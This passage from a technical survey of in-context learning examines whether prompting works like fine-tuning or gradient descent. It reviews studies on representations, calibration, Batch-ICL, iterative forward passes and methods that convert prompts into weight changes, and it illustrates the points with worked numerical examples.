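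The experiment rules out an equivalence between prompting and one particular gradient step, which uses a fixed learning rate and the loss for predicting the passage. It does not rule out an equivalence with a step on some smaller implicit model. The experiment also used passages of facts as contexts, rather than labeled demonstrations.

### When fine-tuning wins

Whether prompting or fine-tuning makes better use of a given set of examples depends on the task. Prompting did better in most of these comparisons, but Ghosh and colleagues found that fine-tuning did better on artificial grammars. A likely reason is that a model learns to judge film reviews and answer questions during pretraining, but has to learn a new grammar from the examples.

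In their experiments, replacing the grammar's symbols while keeping its rules also affected prompting much more than fine-tuning, and prompting did worst with tokens that had barely appeared in pretraining. Fine-tuning worked best after several passes over the same strings (a median of 7.5 for Llama 2 models and 37 for Llama 3 models), whereas repeating the strings in the prompt made performance worse. This shows that a second copy in the prompt does not work like a second pass of training, although repetition also uses up context space, so the comparison doesn't test the algorithm alone.

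### Differences inside the model

Two methods can also give the same answers through different internal representations. *The representation landscape of few-shot learning and fine-tuning in large language models* (2024) compared prompting with five demonstrations to fine-tuning on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The early layers grouped questions by subject more clearly with demonstrations than with fine-tuning, and the paper concludes that the two methods solve the same problem in different ways.

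Shen's co-authors Mishra and Khashabi later worked with Liu on *IA2* (2025), which compared attention outputs in the newer Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models after prompting and after fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The outputs were fairly similar in the first and last layers but diverged in the middle. *IA2* compared the outputs themselves, whereas Deutch and colleagues compared the changes. Comparing outputs should favour similarity, because the prompted and fine-tuned copies share most of their weights, so the divergence is more striking.

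Fine-tuning also led to much more overconfidence than prompting, although accuracy was only slightly lower. With four news articles as demonstrations, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights answered 30.0% of questions correctly when prompted and 27.9% after fine-tuning. Its calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.13 when prompted and 0.52 after fine-tuning.

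Mishra and colleagues next trained models to reproduce the prompted attention outputs without the prompt, before fine-tuning them on the labels. This raised accuracy on film reviews from 65.2% to 90.4%, compared with 85.4% for prompting. Gradient descent can therefore reach weights that make the model behave more like the prompted one, but it needed the attention outputs as a target, and training on the labels alone led to different weights.

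They also report that the weight changes from ordinary fine-tuning were almost orthogonal to those from copying the prompted outputs. This result is weaker than it sounds, because each change occupied only 8 directions, and two random sets of 8 directions in a space of 2,000 dimensions would overlap by just 0.4% on average. Two ordinary fine-tuning runs might also be nearly orthogonal to each other, but Mishra and colleagues compared only models trained by different methods. Models that first copied the prompted outputs and then learned the labels kept a 39% overlap with models that only copied, which is unsurprising because their training on the labels started from the copied solution.

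### High similarity without gradient descent

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Skianis and Likas, 2026) found much greater similarity between prompting and fine-tuning. It tested a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion weights on six simple tasks, such as giving a word's antonym, translating it into French or doubling a number. Each task had 16 demonstrations. Average accuracy was 89.3% with a prompt and between 86.5% and 88.2% with four kinds of gradient-based training. The fine-tuned models gave the same output as the prompted one on 81 to 83% of test items. Fine-tuning and prompting also changed the final token's vector after the last layer in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.72 to 0.82.

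These cosines are far above the 0.1 or 0.2 in the earlier studies, partly because they compare changes in the vector after the last layer, which directly determines the next token. Deutch and colleagues instead averaged the changes in attention output over all layers. Without demonstrations, the Qwen model usually copied its input and got almost everything wrong, so any method that taught it the task had to make the same large change to its output.

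The agreement between outputs is also weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, because every good method gives the right answer. If the prompted and fine-tuned models made their errors independently, they would both be right on 77 to 79% of items. Shared mistakes are more informative, and when the prompted model was wrong, the fine-tuned models repeated its wrong answer only 13 to 18% of the time.

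Skianis and Likas also asked Claude Fable 5.1 and three other advanced models to edit the Qwen model's weights directly, without gradient descent. The edited models agreed with the prompted one on 83 to 85% of items, and their cosines after the last layer ranged from 0.67 to 0.87. Direct editing therefore looked as similar to in-context learning as gradient descent did. As with Deutch and colleagues' untrained models, the measure does not distinguish direct editing from gradient descent.

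The running example shows why even a very high cosine can't identify an algorithm. One batch gradient step from zero changes the weights in the direction (1, −1), and least squares gives (2, −3). These are two different algorithms, but the cosine between their weight changes is 0.98. Two runs of online gradient descent with a step size of ½ can give (0, −1) and (0.75, −0.5) if the demonstrations are in a different order, and the cosine between those is only 0.55.

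The methods differed more clearly when the test conditions changed. When Skianis and Likas rephrased the test prompts as questions and answers, prompting still scored 89%, but a model with a fine-tuned rank-one change fell to 48%. On five other wordings, fine-tuned models scored between 17% and 30%, compared with 80% for prompting. At least in the second test, the prompted model had the advantage of seeing its demonstrations in the new wording. The fine-tuned models had learned the task partly as a response to one format.

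### Do surprising examples have more effect?

Another approach is to test the earlier prediction that, if a model learns from its errors as gradient descent does, surprising examples should affect it more than expected ones.

Zhou, Frank and McCoy (2025) tested this with structural priming in *Is in-context learning a type of error-driven learning?* English speakers can say "gave the child a book" or "gave a book to the child", and both people and language models are more likely to use a structure after encountering it. Each verb also tends to favour one structure. As *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* (2026) summarizes the argument, an error-driven learner should show more priming when a verb appears in the structure it takes less often. Zhou and colleagues concluded from their results that in-context learning involves an implicit error-driven update.

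This is the best behavioural evidence for the gradient account so far, because storing and repeating the prompt's contents would not by itself produce such an effect. But other kinds of learning are also error-driven. Suppose someone estimates that a coin lands heads 90% of the time and gives that estimate the weight of ten earlier tosses. By Bayes' rule, another head raises the estimate by 0.9 percentage points, while a tail lowers it by 8.2. Each change is one eleventh of the difference between the outcome and the current estimate. The update has the same form as a gradient step on squared error, although the calculation only averages the evidence.

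## Turning demonstrations into weight changes

In linear attention, the demonstrations add the matrix Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ to the map that acts on each query. Whether or not this matrix is a gradient step, one can run the demonstrations through the model once, save the matrix for every head, and leave the demonstrations out of later prompts.

Researchers have built working methods from this idea and several looser versions of it, and they sometimes cite implicit fine-tuning as the reason these methods work. But a method may work even if only the additive reading is true, meaning that the demonstrations contribute a separate term that one can store or average. The gradient reading also requires this term to reduce some error on the demonstrations.

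### Saving the matrix

In the running example, the two demonstrations give the matrix (1, −1). Suppose again that the test input has one earlier token, with key (0, 1) and value 3. With the full prompt, the query (3, 1) gives 5. If we drop the demonstrations but keep their matrix, the earlier token contributes 3 and the saved matrix contributes 2, so the output is still 5.

The same replacement works in a deep model. If the first layer's output at the test tokens is unchanged, the second layer receives the same vectors as before, and the same holds for each later layer. Feed-forward blocks and layer normalization process each position separately, so they don't interfere. The replacement requires the causal mask, which keeps the demonstrations' keys and values independent of the test input.

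*Exact Conversion of In-Context Learning to Model Weights in Linearized-Attention Transformers*, by Chen, Hu and colleagues, works out the details. It adds the bias terms mentioned earlier directly to each head's key-value matrix, because the existing key and value projections act only on tokens that are present. If the test input consisted of zero vectors, its key-value matrix would be zero for any choice of projections, but the demonstrations would still have contributed their own.

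With rotary position encodings, removing M demonstration tokens moves the test input M positions to the left, so the saved keys must move by the same amount. In the earlier rotary example without the extra test token, vectors were rotated by 90° per position, and a query at position 3 returned −8. Removing the demonstrations moves this query to position 1, so the saved keys must move to positions −1 and 0. This gives the matrix (−1, −3) and the same output, −8. If the keys stayed at positions 1 and 2, the output would be 8.

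Normalized linear attention also needs the sum of the demonstrations' keys for its denominator. In the example without rotation, this sum is (2, 1). For the query (3, 1), the numerator is then 2 + 3 and the denominator is 7 + 1, the same as with the full prompt.

Chen and colleagues tested the conversion on linear-attention models of five sizes. The relative error in the logits, the scores from which the model computes token probabilities, ranged from 0.00003% to 0.0004%, which is rounding error. They also trained a 12-layer model on sequences of letters in which the letter following certain letters was chosen at random the first time and stayed the same after that. With a prompt that showed these pairings, accuracy was 99.95%. It fell to 2.23% without the prompt and returned to 99.95% when the saved terms replaced the prompt. These terms add about 1% to the number of parameters.

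The conversion strongly supports the additive reading but gives no support to the gradient reading, because it doesn't involve a loss and would be just as exact in an untrained model. The error measurements also used randomly generated prompts. If we compute linear attention as a running matrix, the saved term is the matrix after the model has read the demonstrations, so the conversion amounts to resuming from a saved state.

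For softmax models the conversion is only approximate, because the saved terms represent the exponential with a finite number of features. In GPT-2, leaving out the prompt changed the logits by 16.56%, and adding the saved terms reduced the difference to 9.17%. In one example, where the prompt mentioned Bill Gates, GPT-2 with only the saved terms continued "He is the CEO of" with Microsoft, while the original model without the prompt continued with a cryptocurrency exchange. A softmax model can reuse a prompt exactly by storing all its keys and values, but the storage needed grows with the prompt's length.

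### Averaging separate passes

Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Batch-ICL*, started from Dai and colleagues' theory. They compared an ordinary prompt to training with a batch size of one, since each demonstration's keys and values depend on the demonstrations before it. To imitate a larger batch, they changed the procedure as follows:

1. Run the model once for each demonstration, with only that demonstration and the test input in the prompt.
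2. At a chosen layer, average the attention outputs at the last token over these runs.
3. Run the model on the test input alone, replacing the output at that layer with the average.

With linear attention and the extra test token, the running example gives 3 + 6 = 9 with the first demonstration and 3 − 4 = −1 with the second. The average is 4, which is the test input's own contribution plus half the sum of the two demonstrations' contributions. In a deep model this is only approximate, because each demonstration has already changed the test input's vectors in earlier layers.

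The order of the demonstrations cannot affect the average. On film reviews, Zhang and colleagues compared the method with every possible order of two to five demonstrations, and it beat between 60% and 90% of the orders. With four demonstrations, the accuracies of two Llama 2 models, averaged over ten draws of demonstrations, were:

| Task | 7 billion weights, ordinary prompt | Batch-ICL | 13 billion weights, ordinary prompt | Batch-ICL |
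|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 54.9% | 58.7% | 63.8% | 69.7% |
| Does one statement follow from another? | 53.0% | 65.2% | 78.1% | 79.2% |
| Does a sentence answer a question? | 50.7% | 52.4% | 51.1% | 56.7% |
| News topics | 28.7% | 29.3% | 30.5% | 31.4% |
| Are two sentences paraphrases? | 40.5% | 66.9% | 52.4% | 56.5% |

Accuracy improved in every case, but many of the baselines were near chance, which is 25% for the four news topics. The largest gain, on paraphrases, brought the smaller model to about the score it would get by always answering yes, since about two thirds of the pairs are paraphrases. On English-to-French translation, Batch-ICL did slightly worse than an ordinary prompt.

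Zhang and colleagues also repeated the averaging at successive layers, which they likened to training for several epochs. With four demonstrations, this raised the smaller model's accuracy on film reviews from 58.8% after one epoch to 62.1% after four. However, for this experiment they chose the best layer separately for each test example, which requires knowing the correct answers.

These results don't require the values to be gradients, because averaging removes the effect of order from any set of vectors. The method failed when the averaging was done in early layers, improved abruptly in later ones, and then worked about equally well through the last layer. By the late layers, each run's answer is largely fixed, so averaging there may differ little from combining separate predictions. The main comparisons don't include a simple average of the predictions, which would have tested this.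 The method also doesn't produce a reusable weight change, because every run contains the test input.

### Repeating the forward pass

If one forward pass is one training step, several passes over the same demonstrations might work like further steps. Yang, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Forward Tuning Boosts In-Context Learning in Language Models*, tested a version of this idea that they call Deep-Thinking. In each pass, the demonstration tokens attend both to one another and to a store of keys and values from earlier passes. The model then updates the store:

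stored keys ← η × new keys + (1 − η) × stored keys

and does the same for the values. After the last pass, the test input attends to the store. Yang and colleagues compare η to a learning rate and the number of passes to the number of training steps. They used η = 0.01 and five passes when they had no validation data for choosing these settings.

With these settings, GPT-2 Large's average accuracy on five classification tasks rose from 41.8% to 64.7%. When Yang and colleagues used validation data to choose the demonstrations and the settings, the gain was much smaller, from 65.8% to 72.0%. For Llama 2 with 13 billion weights, the average rose from 81.2% to 83.1%. The ordinary prompts in this comparison scored 95.2% on film reviews and 87.0% on news topics, far above the 63.8% and 30.5% that Zhang and colleagues reported for a model of the same family and size. Yang and colleagues used eight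 demonstrations instead of four and restricted the answers to the candidate labels, but a gap this large still suggests that part of Batch-ICL's gain comes from weak baselines.

Deep-Thinking's update rule is quite unlike a second gradient step on squared error, because it never subtracts a prediction from a label and so doesn't use the remaining errors as its values. In the first layer, the keys and values come directly from the token embeddings, so they are the same in every pass and blending them changes nothing.

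The later layers do change, but this might help for a simpler reason. In an ordinary causal prompt, the first demonstration cannot attend to the second, but from the second pass on it can, because the store contains keys and values from the whole sequence. Deep-Thinking may therefore have much the same benefit as the prefix masks that Ding and colleagues studied. This would also explain why Yang and colleagues found the method less sensitive to the order of the demonstrations. The method's success is evidence that rereading demonstrations helps, but it doesn't specifically support either the gradient or the additive reading.

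### An exact change for one test input

Dherin and colleagues leave attention alone and put the effect of the prompt into the feed-forward block that follows it. Their formula is the one that Goldwaser and colleagues later adapted for Gemma models. If a and a_C are the vectors that enter the block at a test token without and with the demonstrations, and W is the block's first weight matrix, the change is

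ΔW = W (a_C − a) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Since aᵀa = ‖a‖², multiplying ΔW by a gives the missing part, W (a_C − a). Among all changes with this property, ΔW has the smallest sum of squared entries, and it has no effect on inputs orthogonal to a. The residual connection also carries a_C − a past the block, so the full result adds this difference to the block's output bias. In a 10-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the altered model without the prompt matched the original with the prompt to within about 10⁻⁶.

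The price of this exactness, as noted earlier, is that the change depends on the test input. In the running example with the extra token, ignoring the residual connection, different queries require quite different changes:

| Query | Attention output without demonstrations | With demonstrations | Required change to W |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 3 | 5 | ⅔ W |
| (3, 2) | 6 | 7 | ⅙ W |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
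| (3, 0) | 0 | 3 | None exists |

The matrix (1, −1), added inside attention, gives the correct output for all four queries. No single change to W can do this, because the queries (3, 1) and (1, 1) both send 3 into the block but require different results. For linear attention, Dherin and colleagues show how the two kinds of update are related:

ΔW = W (Σᵢ vᵢkᵢᵀ) q aᵀ / ‖a‖²

The sum over the demonstrations is the implicit update, which is the same for every query, and only the factor q aᵀ / ‖a‖² depends on the test input. This dependence also explains why Dherin and colleagues' result is consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that existing attention weights cannot absorb a prompt. Chen and colleagues looked for one change that works for every test input, while Dherin and colleagues allow a different change for each.

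*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the result to every position in the text, again with a separate update for each, and to the standard arrangement of layer normalization and residual connections. Goldwaser and colleagues also covered architectures such as Llama and Falcon. They point out that the equations have infinitely many solutions and that, in theory, changing only the last layer would be enough. They also state that being able to express a prompt as weight changes does not imply that the transformer runs an algorithm that makes those changes.

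### Are these changes gradient steps?

Dherin and colleagues also add the context tokens one at a time and describe the resulting weight changes as a form of online gradient descent. They acknowledge that the gradient form is purely algebraic, but they find the content of each step interesting because it measures how much one more token changes the attention output. With linear attention and specially chosen weights, the steps add up to one batch gradient step on squared error, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

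Their experiments offer some support for a stronger claim. They took a transformer trained on linear regression and fine-tuned its feed-forward weights on the same examples that they put in the prompt. Prompting and fine-tuning lowered the test error in similar ways, and their weight changes pointed in similar directions. But we would most expect this result in a model trained specifically for regression, and the implicit changes could depend on the test input, which fine-tuning did not use. Repeating the comparison with an untrained model, as Deutch and colleagues did for their measures, would show how much of the similarity depends on learning.

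In another experiment, as the context grew, the steps shrank smoothly towards zero in attention models but not in a recurrent network. Dherin and colleagues suggest that this explains why recurrent networks learn less well from context. But shrinking steps are weak evidence of learning, because softmax attention returns a weighted average. Adding one item to an average of n typically moves it by about 1/n, whether or not the average is useful for the task.

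### One change for many inputs

To make a change reusable, one has to find a compromise between the changes that different inputs require. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, do this by least squares. For a set of example texts, they record the vector aᵢ at each token without the prompt and the difference δᵢ that the prompt makes. They then choose the matrix that best reproduces all the required effects:

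ΔW = (Σᵢ W δᵢ aᵢᵀ) (Σᵢ aᵢ aᵢᵀ)⁻¹

They also add the average of the differences δᵢ as a bias. This average is essentially a steering vector, which researchers commonly obtain by averaging the difference in a model's activations between two kinds of prompt.

For the queries (3, 1) and (3, 2) in the running example, the matrix formula gives a change of about 0.27 W. With this change, the block processes the attention outputs 3 and 6 as if they were 3.8 and 7.6, but the correct values are 5 and 7. Real models have much longer vectors, so a single matrix can fit many more cases, but it still has to generalize to inputs outside the example set.

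Mazzawi and colleagues applied the method layer by layer to a Gemma 3 model with 1 billion weights, mostly using instructions instead of demonstrations as the prompt. Ten or fewer example texts were enough for most of the tasks:

| Task | Original model with the prompt | Altered model without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding or multiplying three numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Translating French words (similarity score) | 97.4% | 92.7% |
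| Translating Spanish words (similarity score) | 98.4% | 95.0% |
| Naming a country's capital | 79.0% | 47.6% |
| Looking up a new dictionary of 32 entries | 100% | 91% |

The arithmetic scores are the best over ten update steps on a test set of only 20 problems. The dictionaries are the most relevant test of learning from a prompt, because the model could not have known their contents beforehand. When the questions were worded differently from those used to compute the weight change, accuracy on the 32-entry dictionary fell from 91% to 42.7%, a drop the researchers attribute to overfitting. Fine-tuned models were similarly sensitive to wording in Skianis and Likas's tests.

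Here the researchers, rather than the model, minimize the error, which is the difference between the model's activations with and without the prompt. This is closer to Mishra and colleagues' training on prompted attention outputs than to anything the model does while processing the prompt. The results show that a fixed weight change can approximate some prompts well over a narrow range of inputs. This is a limited form of the additive reading, and it does not show whether the original forward pass follows a gradient.

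*Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) reports converting in the opposite direction, from weight updates to vectors added to the model's activations, with nearly identical accuracy. If either can produce the same behaviour, describing a prompt's effect as a weight change is partly a matter of choice.

Adding demonstrations to a model whose weights have been edited can also make it less accurate. Skianis and Likas found that their directly edited models, given no examples, performed about as well as the unedited model with eight. Adding one example to the prompt lowered the accuracy of every edited model by 5 to 18 percentage points, and accuracy recovered only with further examples. The edits had been fitted to the last token's vector in prompts without examples, and the added example changed that vector.
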